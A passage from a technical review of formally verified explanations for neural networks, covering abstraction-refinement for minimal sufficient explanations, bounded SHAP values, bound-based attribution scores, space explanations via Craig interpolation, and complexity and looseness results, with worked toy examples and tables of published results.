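class 1 = 2·h1 + h2 + h3, class 2 = h1 + h2 + 5·h3 + 10.

At (0, 1, 1) the scores are 15 and 46, so the prediction is class 2. The table gives interval bounds on the two scores.

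| Inputs held fixed | Hidden neurons merged | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proved sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u2, u3 | none | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| u2, u3 | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| u3 | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| u3 | h1 and h2 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

When all three neurons are merged, {u2, u3} passes but {u3} fails, because the two score ranges overlap. Separating h3 from the other two removes the overlap, so {u3} then passes.

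In this illustration, merging means replacing several neurons with one whose interval covers all of theirs, and adding up their outgoing weights. This shortcut works here because no outgoing weight is negative, but it is not sound in general. On the three-input network, the two ReLUs have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so the merged network would give a margin of exactly 0.6 at (1, 1, 1), where the true margin is 1.1. The actual method uses the construction from Ladner and Althoff, as Bassan and colleagues explain in their appendix. Applied to the toy network with only u3 fixed, that construction gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55 even with all three neurons merged, so {u3} passes at once, and the spurious failure in the third row comes entirely from the shortcut.

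### The algorithm and its minimality proof

The full method combines merging with the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Take the next feature. Build a reduced network for the region in which this feature and all the freed ones vary, keeping 10% of the neurons at first.
3. Test the feature on the reduced network. If the proof succeeds, free the feature and return to step 2.
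4. If it fails, run the original network on the counterexample. If the prediction changes, keep the feature fixed for good and return to step 2.
5. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and return to step 3. At 100%, the reduced network is the original one.

Restoring neurons may not tighten the bounds if the program chooses the merged neurons afresh at each level, because it might merge a neuron that the coarser network had kept. Bassan and colleagues therefore let a refined network merge only neurons that the coarser one had also merged. The refined network's output set then lies inside the coarser network's set, and both contain the original output. So any set of features sufficient on a coarse network stays sufficient on every refinement of it. The search continues from the feature set it has reached, and the explanation can only shrink as the network grows.

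The minimality proposition is that the algorithm returns a minimal explanation of the original network, the same one that plain deletion would find with the same feature order. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final set contains a feature that could be dropped. The algorithm cannot have found a real counterexample when it tested that feature, so it must have kept refining until a proof succeeded, at the latest on the original network. But it would then have dropped the feature.

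The algorithm uses a spurious counterexample only as a signal to refine. Earlier work on verification also used the counterexample to decide how to refine. Elboher and colleagues compare how the original and merged neurons behave on the counterexample, weight the differences by the connections involved, and split off the neuron that merging changed the most. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) guarantees that its refinement excludes the given counterexample, and reports cutting the time of two exact verifiers by up to 86% and 78%. The algorithm here restores a tenth of the network at a time, which is simpler but may restore many neurons unrelated to the failure.

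### Time saved and explanation sizes

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with plain deletion on the original network, using images from MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The times below are averages over 100 images, from a comparison that also covered the sampling methods Anchors and SIS. The sizes are the average number of pixels, out of 784 for MNIST and 1,024 for the other two, that were still fixed when a time limit ran out.

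| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Full run, with refinement | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time saved | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size, original network | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Size, best single level of merging | 285.5 | 310.6 | 292.6 |
| Size, with refinement | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

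The explanation sizes mostly reflect speed. On MNIST, plain deletion takes about 0.27 seconds per pixel, so it can test roughly 377 pixels in 100 seconds. That leaves 407 untested, close to the reported average size of 408.7. The standard explanation is twice as large at the time limit because about half of the pixels are still untested. The minimality proposition implies that both methods would return the same set if they had unlimited time and an exact verifier.

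A single GTSRB explanation still takes just under three hours with refinement, compared with six and a half on the original network. The saving depends on most features being decided on small networks, as Bassan and colleagues found. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) makes the general point that refinement is useful only if it reaches a conclusion before restoring the original network. On GTSRB, an average test takes 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. Going through all nine reduced levels takes about 80 seconds, while a test on the original network takes about 23. Bassan and colleagues reduce this time by starting the next feature at the level where the last proof succeeded, instead of going through all the levels again.

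The gain from changing levels varies by dataset. On MNIST, the best single level of merging (50% of neurons kept) leaves 81 more pixels in the explanation than refinement does. On CIFAR-10, always keeping 90% of the neurons gives explanations within three pixels of the full method's. An average test on CIFAR-10 takes about 1.8 seconds on the original network, 0.93 seconds at 90% and 0.90 seconds at 50%, so removing the first tenth of the neurons seems to account for nearly all the reduction in time.

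Bassan and colleagues expect a greater advantage on larger networks with more nonlinear units, but their test on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size does not show that trend, with savings of 29%, 25% and 29%. The type of unit seems to matter more. Refinement reduced the size at the time limit by only 14% on a ReLU version of the MNIST network, compared with 50% on the sigmoid version, which fits the idea that saturated sigmoid neurons are easy to merge. On a small text classifier with few nonlinear units, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

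They also report 36 seconds per explanation for a network that guides taxiing aircraft, compared with 8,815 seconds in the published results for VeriX. The two methods used different verifiers as well as different algorithms, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to merging.

The GTSRB sizes deserve some caution because the paper gives two values for refinement at the same time limit, 230.6 in the main table and 101.7 in another. Since 101.7 is also the standard deviation of the standard method's result, a copying error seems likely. The regions were also small, with a radius of 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 network was not very robust, so its radius was only 0.001. On a 256-step brightness scale, that is about a quarter of one step, so the region contains no other image that an ordinary file could store. In a separate MNIST experiment, increasing the radius ε from 0.007 to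 0.012 raised the average explanation size from 59 to 219 pixels.

### What minimality requires of the verifier

The minimality proof assumes a complete verifier, as does the corresponding proof for VeriX. The experiments used CORA, which, according to Ladner and Althoff, passes zonotopes through the network and encloses each layer's output. This makes its proofs sound, but the enclosure can be too loose to prove a true claim even when no neurons are merged. Bassan and colleagues note that exact solving is available for piecewise-linear networks, but their MNIST and GTSRB networks use sigmoid units, which are not piecewise linear.

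With an incomplete verifier, the algorithm can reach the original network, fail to find a proof, and have only a spurious counterexample. The published pseudocode has no exit for this case, so an implementation has to add one. The safe choice is to keep the feature, which leaves the explanation sufficient but possibly not minimal.

This happens even on the toy network. Bassan and colleagues call {u3} a minimal explanation of the original network there. But subtracting the class 1 score from the class 2 score gives a margin of

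10 + 2·u1 + 2·u2 + 19·u3,

which is at least 10 for every possible input. The prediction never changes, so the empty set is sufficient and {u3} is not minimal. With nothing fixed, the interval bounds are 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails, although bounding the margin directly would succeed. Restoring more neurons would not help, because this is already the full network.

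*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), which also relies on a complete verifier, notes that such verifiers are often constrained by numerical tolerances and time limits.

A complete verifier is enough to prove minimality, but it is not necessary. As De Palma and colleagues observe, proving that an explanation is minimal requires a real counterexample for each feature in it. Any tool may find these counterexamples, including a fast search that proves nothing when it fails. Anyone can then check them by running the model once per feature and confirming that each counterexample changes only that feature and the freed ones. An explanation with a counterexample for every feature is minimal even if an incomplete verifier produced it. Bassan and colleagues do not report how many kept features had a counterexample, so their results establish that the explanations are sufficient, but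 not how many are minimal.

### After a timeout or an "unknown"

As with plain deletion, if the procedure stops early, the explanation is still sufficient, and a feature with a real counterexample cannot be dropped from it on its own. A feature that the verifier could not decide or had not yet tested may or may not be needed.

Undecided features can make up most of the list. De Palma and colleagues report that computing proven minimal explanations has been possible for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On networks of about 230,000 ReLUs, with 60 seconds allowed per test, the standard search ran for several hours per image and found no real counterexamples. Letting the undecided features vary in later tests was crucial to finding some.

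That change can also make the explanation larger than necessary. Consider again the margin ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 0.5 at (1, 1), and suppose the verifier times out on x1. The standard search keeps x1 fixed, proves that x2 can vary, and returns {x1}, which is minimal. If the program instead lets x1 vary while testing x2, it finds the real counterexample (−1, −1) and lists x2 as well. This counterexample changes both features, so it does not show that x2 is needed once x1 is fixed. The resulting explanation, {x1, x2}, is sufficient but not minimal. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but argue that their explanations are more informative than standard ones.

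Bassan and colleagues present early stopping as an advantage of their method, since a user can watch the explanation shrink from level to level and stop when it is small enough. They also colour each pixel by the share of neurons the network had when the pixel became free, and suggest that the colours give a finer interpretation of the prediction. For one traffic sign, the red circle around the edge was already free at 10%, so they infer that it does not seem very important.

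The colours are weaker evidence than that. A pixel's level depends on its influence, but also on how tight the bounds had to be and which pixels the program had freed before it. The proof for the red circle covers only brightness changes of at most 0.01, so the network might still respond to a circle of a different colour.

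## Bounding attribution scores and describing whole regions

A sufficient explanation does not show how much each fixed feature contributes, and it covers only inputs that match the explained one exactly on those features. Some methods can show each feature's contribution by computing sound lower and upper bounds on its numerical score. A solver can also extend the explanation to more inputs by turning its proof about one input into a formula for a continuous region where the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same.

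### SHAP values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores features by treating them as players who join a game one at a time. The set S of features that have already joined is a *coalition*. These features have their actual values, the others take values from some background data, and v(S) is the model's average output on the resulting inputs. When feature i joins, the output changes by its *marginal contribution*:

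Δᵢ(S) = v(S with i added) − v(S).

The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions that do not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ λ(|S|)·Δᵢ(S), where λ(k) = 1 / (n·C(n − 1, k)).

Here n is the number of features and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 1. These weights add up to 1, and using them is equivalent to averaging over every order in which the features could be added. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the model's output on the explained input minus its average output on the background data.

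For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), with an all-zero input as the only background example, the ReLU terms contribute 0.5 when x1, x2 or both are present. So x1 adds 0.5 if x2 is absent and 0 if x2 is present. The two cases have equal weight, so x1 has a SHAP value of 0.25. By symmetry, x2 also has a value of 0.25. Since x3 always adds 0.6, its value is 0.6. The three values add up to 1.1, which is the margin at (1, 1, 1) minus the margin of 0 at the all-zero input.

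In a model with n features, each feature's SHAP value is an average over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other features. Computing SHAP values exactly for neural networks is #P-hard, which complexity theorists consider harder than NP-hard, so most software estimates them from a sample of coalitions.

### Bounding SHAP values

Boetius and colleagues instead bound many coalitions at once. For one feature i, their algorithm works as follows:

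1. Put all the coalitions into one group, called a *branch*. In general, a branch has a list of included features and a list of excluded ones, and consists of every coalition that contains all the former and none of the latter.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on Δᵢ(S) that hold for every coalition in the branch.
3. Multiply each branch's bounds by the total weight of its coalitions and add up the results. This gives a lower and an upper bound on φᵢ.
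4. If the two bounds are still too far apart, pick a branch and a feature that is on neither of its lists. Split the branch into the coalitions with that feature and those without it, then return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the bound propagation that verifiers already use, but this works on ranges of numbers and a coalition is a set. The algorithm therefore represents a coalition by a mask, with a 1 for each feature that has joined and a 0 for each one that has not. Each feature's input to the model is then mask × actual value + (1 − mask) × background value. Letting the undecided masks vary continuously between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary box of inputs. The box includes blends of actual and background values that no coalition produces, so the bounds remain sound but can be looser. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that these blends added very little looseness compared with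 the bound propagation itself.

Step 3 needs the total weight of a branch without listing its coalitions. If the branch has r included features and s features on its two lists together, the weight is

Λ = 1 / ((s + 1)·C(s, r)).

The proof is easiest to follow as a random experiment. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 at random, and let each feature other than i join with probability t. A particular coalition of size k then occurs with probability ∫ t^k·(1 − t)^(n − 1 − k) dt, which equals λ(k). The weight of a branch is the probability that its r included features all join and its s − r excluded features all stay out, whatever the undecided ones do:

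Λ = ∫ t^r·(1 − t)^(s − r) dt = r!·(s − r)! / (s + 1)!,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the formula above. It does not depend on n, because the undecided features impose no condition.

For x1 in the three-input network, the first branch has r = s = 0 and weight 1. Let m be the relaxed mask of x2. With x1 present, the ReLU terms contribute 0.5 for any m. Without x1, they contribute the smaller of m and 0.5. The contribution of x1 is therefore between 0 and 0.5. Linear bounds reproduce this range exactly, so the first bound on its SHAP value is [0, 0.5].

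Splitting on x2 gives two branches, each with weight 1/2. x1 contributes exactly 0 in the branch that includes x2 and exactly 0.5 in the other. Both bounds on φ are therefore 0 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, and the algorithm finishes without splitting on x3. If it had split on x3 first, both branches would still have the range [0, 0.5] and neither bound would have improved.

The process always ends, because after enough splits every branch contains a single coalition, where bound propagation is exact. That can take 2ⁿ⁻¹ branches. A user who needs a value only to within some tolerance can stop much earlier, because the bounds are valid at every stage. If the model is linear, the first branch is enough, because a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition.

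The published implementation bounds the values of all the features together to avoid repeating work. It splits the set of all coalitions once, bounds v(S) in each branch, and combines these bounds into a lower and an upper bound for each feature. This can loosen the bounds. In the three-input network, the first bound on v is [0, 1.1], which bounds each SHAP value only between −1.1 and 1.1, even for x3, whose contribution is constant. Exact values need six branches, compared with eight coalitions. The result for linear models also does not apply to this implementation, because v(S) changes with the coalition even when each contribution is constant.

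### How far the exact computation reaches

Boetius and colleagues compared their algorithm with ExactSHAP, a well-optimised program that enumerates all coalitions. They explained ten test inputs from each dataset, using 100 background examples. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output, and a dash means the program ran out of memory or exceeded 600 seconds.

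| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
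| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Exact SHAP values can now be computed for up to 25 features, up from 20 with enumeration. Bounds can be computed for many more, but the wider ones may not be informative. The SHAP values of the 60 Sonar features add up to the output minus the background average. If that average is small, a typical feature has a value of about 1/60 of the output, or 1.7%. An error of 10% would then be too large to show whether most features count for or against the prediction. In a separate test on one Sonar input, the error was still 1.13% of the output after 400 seconds.

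The difficulty depends more on the shape of the function than on the number of features, which predicts it poorly. The algorithm found no tight bounds for a hepatitis dataset with 28 features, or for two others with 56 and 58. On the Mushroom data, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a small ReLU network and 670 seconds for one of the same size with tanh units, which have no linear pieces. The width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches needed later (0.96 on logarithmic scales), so a user can identify a hopeless case early.

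The largest claim is for a digit image divided into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, with missing patches set to zero. That makes 2⁶⁴ coalitions, and the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds. Boetius and colleagues attribute this to bounds that showed v was constant across many coalitions. Black patches probably account for most of this, since replacing a black patch with zeros changes nothing. The run took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits, or at most about two million splits, enough to enumerate every combination of 21 patches. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method could handle 64 patches that all affect v.

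"Exact" also refers to one choice of background data. Another 100 background examples would generally give different SHAP values, each set equally exact.

### Testing the estimators

Exact values let researchers measure an estimator's error on a neural network directly. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, which fits a regression to sampled coalitions, and TreeMSR, a newer estimator. They repeated each run 100 times and increased the sample size until the graphics card ran out of memory. Neither estimator matched the accuracy of the verified bounds on the Mushroom, Default or Auto data, even at the largest sample size.

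A single run is much faster, however. For KernelSHAP at the largest sample size, 100 runs took 346 seconds on Mushroom, 123 on Default and 351 on Auto, so one run took about one to four seconds. The exact, verified computation took 25, 133 and 316 seconds. One run does not show how far the estimate might be from the truth, and while 100 runs show how much the estimates vary, they take longer than the exact computation on two of the three datasets.

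In a second comparison, with the average input as the only background example, LeverageSHAP had lower mean squared errors than KernelSHAP. Earlier tests on smaller problems had similar results. TreeMSR's accuracy varied a lot between datasets, which had not been apparent when its developers tested it on tree models. The errors appear only in plots, so the comparison is more useful for ranking the methods than for getting precise figures.

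One dataset in that comparison, Steel, had bounds but no exact values, so Boetius and colleagues measured the error as the distance from the estimate to the nearer bound. They called this error "optimistic", which is correct when the estimate lies outside the bounds. But an estimate inside the bounds might be exactly right and still receive a positive error, unless it equals a bound.

### Whether SHAP values track relevance

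Researchers in formal explanation call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation. On the three-input network, with the whole cube as the region, only x3 is relevant, but x1 and x2 each have a SHAP value of 0.25. These values are exact, so the mismatch is not due to estimation error.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024) that such conflicts make SHAP values misleading as measures of importance. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge this and other critiques, and write that they aim to compute exact values of a score people already use, not to defend SHAP's foundations.

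On the three-input network, SHAP and sufficiency conflict partly because SHAP divides up the size of the margin, whereas sufficiency concerns only its sign. They also cover different inputs. With an all-zero background, SHAP uses only the eight inputs whose features are 0 or 1, rather than the whole region. If those eight inputs were the whole region, x1 = 1 alone would guarantee a positive margin, as would x2 = 1 or x3 = 1, so all three features would be relevant.

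Aligning the questions does not always remove the conflict. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and returns b if a is 1 and c if a is 0. We explain its output of 1 at a = b = c = 1, and both methods consider all eight inputs, which SHAP treats as equally likely. The minimal explanations are {a, b} and {b, c}, so every feature is relevant. The SHAP values follow from the definition:

| Feature | Minimal explanations that contain it | SHAP value |
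|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | 0 |
| b | {a, b} and {b, c} | 0.375 |
| c | {b, c} | 0.125 |

Feature a, which selects which of the other two features the model uses, has an attribution score of exactly zero. If only b is already included, adding a raises the average output from 0.75 to 1. If only c is already included, adding a lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5. These two effects cancel, and adding a changes nothing in the other cases.

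The opposite error, giving a nonzero score to an irrelevant feature, is even easier to produce. Suppose a model returns 1 when a or b is 1. At the input a = 1, b = 0, changing b would not change the output, so b is irrelevant. But the SHAP value of b is −0.125, because across random inputs an output of 1 is less likely when b is 0.

Both numbers are correct answers to a question about averages, and an average may be what the user wants when asking about the size of an output, such as how a price breaks down. But someone auditing a model for the use of a protected characteristic cannot treat a SHAP value of zero as evidence that the model does not use that characteristic, even if the zero was computed exactly.

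One remedy is to keep Shapley's weights and change v. Let v(S) be 1 if S is a sufficient explanation and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so no contribution is negative. An irrelevant feature always contributes 0, because if S is sufficient with the feature added, the enlarged set contains a minimal explanation, which cannot include the irrelevant feature, so S was already sufficient. A relevant feature gets a positive value, because it completes at least one minimal explanation. On the model above, the new values are 1/6 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/6 for c, but they no longer measure the size of any output.

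*Formal feature attribution*, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed in 2023, uses a simpler count. A feature's score is the share of all minimal explanations that contain it, so b scores 1 in the example and a and c score 1/2 each. A score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Computing exact scores requires listing every minimal explanation, and a single prediction can have hundreds of thousands. If the list is incomplete, any feature that appears in a listed explanation is still guaranteed a positive score, but the shares are only estimates.

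Substituting abstract explanations in this count can give wrong scores. On the three-input network, linear bounds produce the explanations {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Counting these would give x1 and x2 a score of 1/2 each, but their true scores are 0.

### Scores taken directly from bounds

Other methods compute attribution scores from sound bounds. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVA (explaining using verified perturbation analysis), which first bounds how badly the prediction could go wrong anywhere in the region. It then fixes one feature or image patch at its actual value and computes the bound again. The more the bound improves, the higher the feature or patch ranks. Unlike a sampling method, EVA accounts for every input in the region.

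In terms of the margin, the score is the lower bound with the feature fixed minus the lower bound with nothing fixed. On the three-input network over the whole cube, linear bounds with the best slopes give:

| Held at 1 | Lowest true margin | Linear lower bound | True improvement | Improvement in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.6 | −1.35 | – | – |
| x1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| x2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
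| x3 | 0.6 | −0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Fixing x1 does not change the worst case, but it tightens the bound, which raises x1's importance score. Each bound in the table is proved, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference, so the ranking has no guarantee. Plain intervals happen to give the correct scores of 0, 0 and 1.2 here, although none of their bounds is tighter than the corresponding linear one.

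Running the model on a few inputs would solve this problem. The margin at (−1, −1, −1) is −0.6, so with nothing fixed the true minimum lies between −1.35 and −0.6. With x1 fixed, the linear bound and the input (1, −1, −1) show that the minimum is exactly −0.6. The improvement from fixing x1 is therefore between 0 and 0.75. The same method gives an improvement between 0.45 and 1.95 for x3, which proves that fixing x3 raises the minimum.

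For large networks, EVA estimates the ranges of an intermediate layer from sampled inputs and applies verified bounds only to the layers after it. The output bounds are therefore not guaranteed for the original region, because an unsampled input could produce values outside the estimated ranges.

In *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, Pal, Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2024) compute feature importance from a single sound approximation. As in a zonotope, each feature gets its own variable between −1 and 1. Passing these variables through the support vector machine gives its score as a constant plus a multiple of each variable, plus one term that covers all the approximation errors. A feature's importance is the absolute value of its variable's coefficient. For example, if the score is 2·x1 − x2 and both features are between 0 and 1, the score becomes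 0.5 + e1 − 0.5·e2, where e1 and e2 are the variables for x1 and x2, so x1 has importance 1 and x2 has importance 0.5. The computation needs no dataset.

This method proves that the final expression contains every score the machine can produce in the region. The claim that the coefficients measure importance is empirical. Pal and colleagues support it with experiments in which their measure tracked the classifier's sensitivity to small changes better than permutation importance, a common score based on shuffling a feature's values in a dataset. A small coefficient does not prove that a feature is unimportant, because a nonlinear effect can end up in the error term. If the score were x² with x between −1 and 1, the standard expression would be 0.5 plus an error of up to 0.5. The coefficient of x would be zero, even though x alone determines the score.

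### From one input to a region

Neither a score nor a sufficient set can express a relation such as "the prediction holds as long as the sum of these two features is large". *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) allows any logical formula over the inputs. A formula is a *space explanation* of a class if the network assigns that class to every input that satisfies the formula.

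Kolárik and colleagues compare several kinds of explanation on the earlier network, which takes inputs between 0 and 4 and has several minimal explanations for its prediction at (1, 1, 3). The last row and the percentages below come from a short calculation using the network's formulas.

| Formula | Shape | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | line | 0% |
| 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 | box | 19% |
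| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | prism | 50% |
| 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2 | everything the model puts in this class | 91% |

The first row is a sufficient explanation in the usual sense. It covers none of the volume because it requires two features to match exactly. The third row covers half the space with a single inequality, which no box can express.

Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas with *Craig interpolation*, a technique from logic. If two statements A and B cannot both be true, a Craig interpolant is a third statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that A and B share. Here A is the statement that the input equals the explained one. B is the statement that the input is within its allowed range, the outputs are those the network computes from it, and the predicted class is not the one being explained. A and B contradict each other because the network predicts the class being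 explained for that input. They share only the input variables, so the interpolant is a formula about the input. It is true of the explained input, and because it contradicts B, every allowed input that satisfies it gets the same prediction.

A solver builds the interpolant from its proof that A and B are contradictory. For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), one such proof notes that both ReLUs are active there, which makes the margin 0.5 + 0.6·x3. It needs three facts:

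x1 + x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.6·x3 > 0.

Together these form a space explanation that covers 26% of the cube. The first inequality follows from the second, so we can drop it.

For the explained input, x1 + x2 is 2 and x3 is 1, while the proof only needs them to be at least 0.5 and −5/6. An interpolation algorithm can put each threshold anywhere between the input's value and the proof's minimum. Thresholds at the input's values leave only the point (1, 1, 1). Thresholds halfway between give x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25 and x3 ≥ 1/12, which covers 3% of the cube, and thresholds at the proof's minimums cover 26%. Logicians call the formula that covers less the *stronger* one.

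A different proof would give a different region. For example, the linear lower bound on this network's margin, 0.6·x3 + 0.625·(x1 + x2) − 0.75, also proves the prediction wherever it is positive. The region where it is positive covers 12% of the cube and neither contains the first region nor lies inside it. So the formula depends partly on which proof the solver finds, just as a minimal explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features.

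### Formula sizes and times

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three networks. The table gives averages per explained input for one of the weaker settings, which produces larger regions.

| Model | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Classes | Inequalities in the formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 50 | 2 | 51.0 | 0.04 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 | 7 | 46.1 | 0.30 s |
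| MNIST digits | 784 | 200 | 10 | 209.0 | 10.42 s |

Each explanation takes a single solver call, which is easy because A fixes every input and leaves little to search. For the heart-attack model, a minimal sufficient explanation took 13 calls and 0.08 seconds. Widening one into intervals took about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds.

In every row, the number of inequalities is almost exactly the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9), a pattern that Labbaf and colleagues do not discuss. The three-input network above also fits, with two neurons and one rival. This suggests that a typical formula has one condition per neuron, keeping it active or inactive as it is at the explained input, and one per rival class, keeping that class's score below the predicted class's. If so, the region lies within a single linear piece of the network. That would explain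 why the method is fast, but it would also mean that formulas get longer as networks grow and cover only a small part of a large network's input space.

A formula with 51 inequalities over 13 medical variables is hard for most people to read. Labbaf and colleagues shorten formulas by removing inequalities that the proof does not need, which also enlarges the region. On the heart-attack model, removing as many as possible left an average of 6.4 inequalities but raised the time from 0.04 to 7.95 seconds. On the other two models, full reduction exceeded the two-hour limit per dataset, and for digits even a partial reduction exceeded it. One of the other settings produced digit formulas averaging more than 67,000 inequalities.

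Labbaf and colleagues report that their method "relaxed" 100% of the features in the heart-attack model, compared with 38% for minimal sufficient explanations. The two figures measure different things, because a feature counts as relaxed if the formula allows it more than one value, even if the range is tiny, whereas a sufficient explanation frees a feature over its entire domain. When they checked whether their regions contained the interval explanations, they consistently found that neither contained the other. If the interpolation starts from an interval explanation instead of a single input, the result always contains that explanation. This took 2.53 seconds on average.

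### Reading a region in many dimensions

A region in 13 dimensions is hard to picture. A *projection* onto two features shows every pair of values that occurs somewhere in the region, so it can make the region look much larger than it is. Labbaf and colleagues found that with their weakest setting, the projection always filled the plot, even though the formula did not cover the whole input space. A *slice* fixes all the other features at the explained patient's values. It is accurate for the two features it shows but gives no information about patients who differ in any other feature.

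Slices can follow the model's decision boundary closely. The method can also interpolate over just two features from the start, which usually gives shorter formulas. In one example, the model predicts a high risk of heart attack as age rises and blood pressure falls. Labbaf and colleagues say this relation resembles the real world. Doctors usually regard high blood pressure as the danger, so the plot may instead reflect an oddity of the model or its 303 training examples, though the proof holds either way.

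For images, Kolárik and colleagues display the point in the region with the smallest norm, in effect the darkest image that the formula covers. The pixels that stay bright are those that cannot darken much within the region. For a handwritten 6, the stronger setting gave a smoother, more recognisable picture than the weaker one, although it covers a smaller region. They see this as a general tension between how much an explanation covers and how easily a person can interpret it. Coverage can be measured, for instance by volume or by testing whether one region contains another, but they judge readability by looking at the pictures.

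The method scales differently from the deletion algorithm. Using two hidden layers of 50 neurons, Labbaf and colleagues enlarged digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. VeriX's running time rose steeply because it tests every pixel, while their own tool's stayed fairly stable. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, their tool slowed down more than VeriX did. Their tool passes an exact encoding of the network to a general-purpose solver, without the shortcuts that dedicated neural network verifiers use.

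## Applying sound approximations to larger networks

Dedicated verifiers are faster than general-purpose solvers, but they also scale poorly to larger networks. Exact methods can take exponential time. Fast methods always finish, but their bounds get looser as the network gets deeper and the region gets wider.

### What the complexity results imply

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it takes one run of the model, but finding one can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. This is a standard NP-complete problem. A network can encode it with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and a margin that adds up

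- ReLU(c − a − b) for the clause "a or b or not c", and a similar term for every other clause;
- a − ReLU(2a − 1) for the variable a, and a similar term for every other variable.

No term is negative. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, a clause's term is 0 exactly when the clause is true. A variable's term is its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is 0 only at those two values. The margin can therefore reach 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and the empty set is a sufficient explanation exactly when no assignment does. A program that quickly decided sufficiency for every network with a single hidden layer could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP.

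Computing exact SHAP values is harder still, because it requires counting. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the function ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause terms) returns 1 if the input satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If the background data consist of all possible inputs of 0s and 1s, the average output is the share of inputs that satisfy the formula. The SHAP values for an input add up to its output minus this average, so a fast way to compute them would also be a fast way to count the satisfying assignments, which is the standard #P-hard problem.

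These results concern the hardest networks of each size, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyze. Few networks encode a logic puzzle, and only a few ReLUs may be unstable in a small region. Size alone is also a poor predictor of difficulty, as Boetius and colleagues found for SHAP values.

If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, the results rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and always fast. So any fast, sound verifier must return "unknown" for some true claims. A single input can refute a false claim, but some true claims probably have no short proof in any proof system.

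### How looseness grows with depth

A small example shows how errors build up over several layers. Take a block of two ReLUs that computes

T(z) = 3·(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)) − 1.

The difference in brackets limits z to values between 0 and 1, and the rest of the formula stretches the result to between −1 and 2. If the input can be anything from −1 to 2, the output also covers exactly that range, however many blocks we chain together. But the computed bounds get wider with each block we add.

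| Blocks | True range | Linear bounds, best slopes | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | −2 to 3 | −4 to 5 |
| 2 | −1 to 2 | −3.4 to 4.4 | −13 to 14 |
| 3 | −1 to 2 | −5.4 to 6.4 | −40 to 41 |
| 4 | −1 to 2 | −8.5 to 9.5 | −121 to 122 |

After successive blocks, the intervals exceed the true range by 3, 12, 39 and 120 at each end, because each block triples the incoming error and adds 3. The linear bounds widen more slowly, by a factor per block that falls towards 1.5, but still exponentially.

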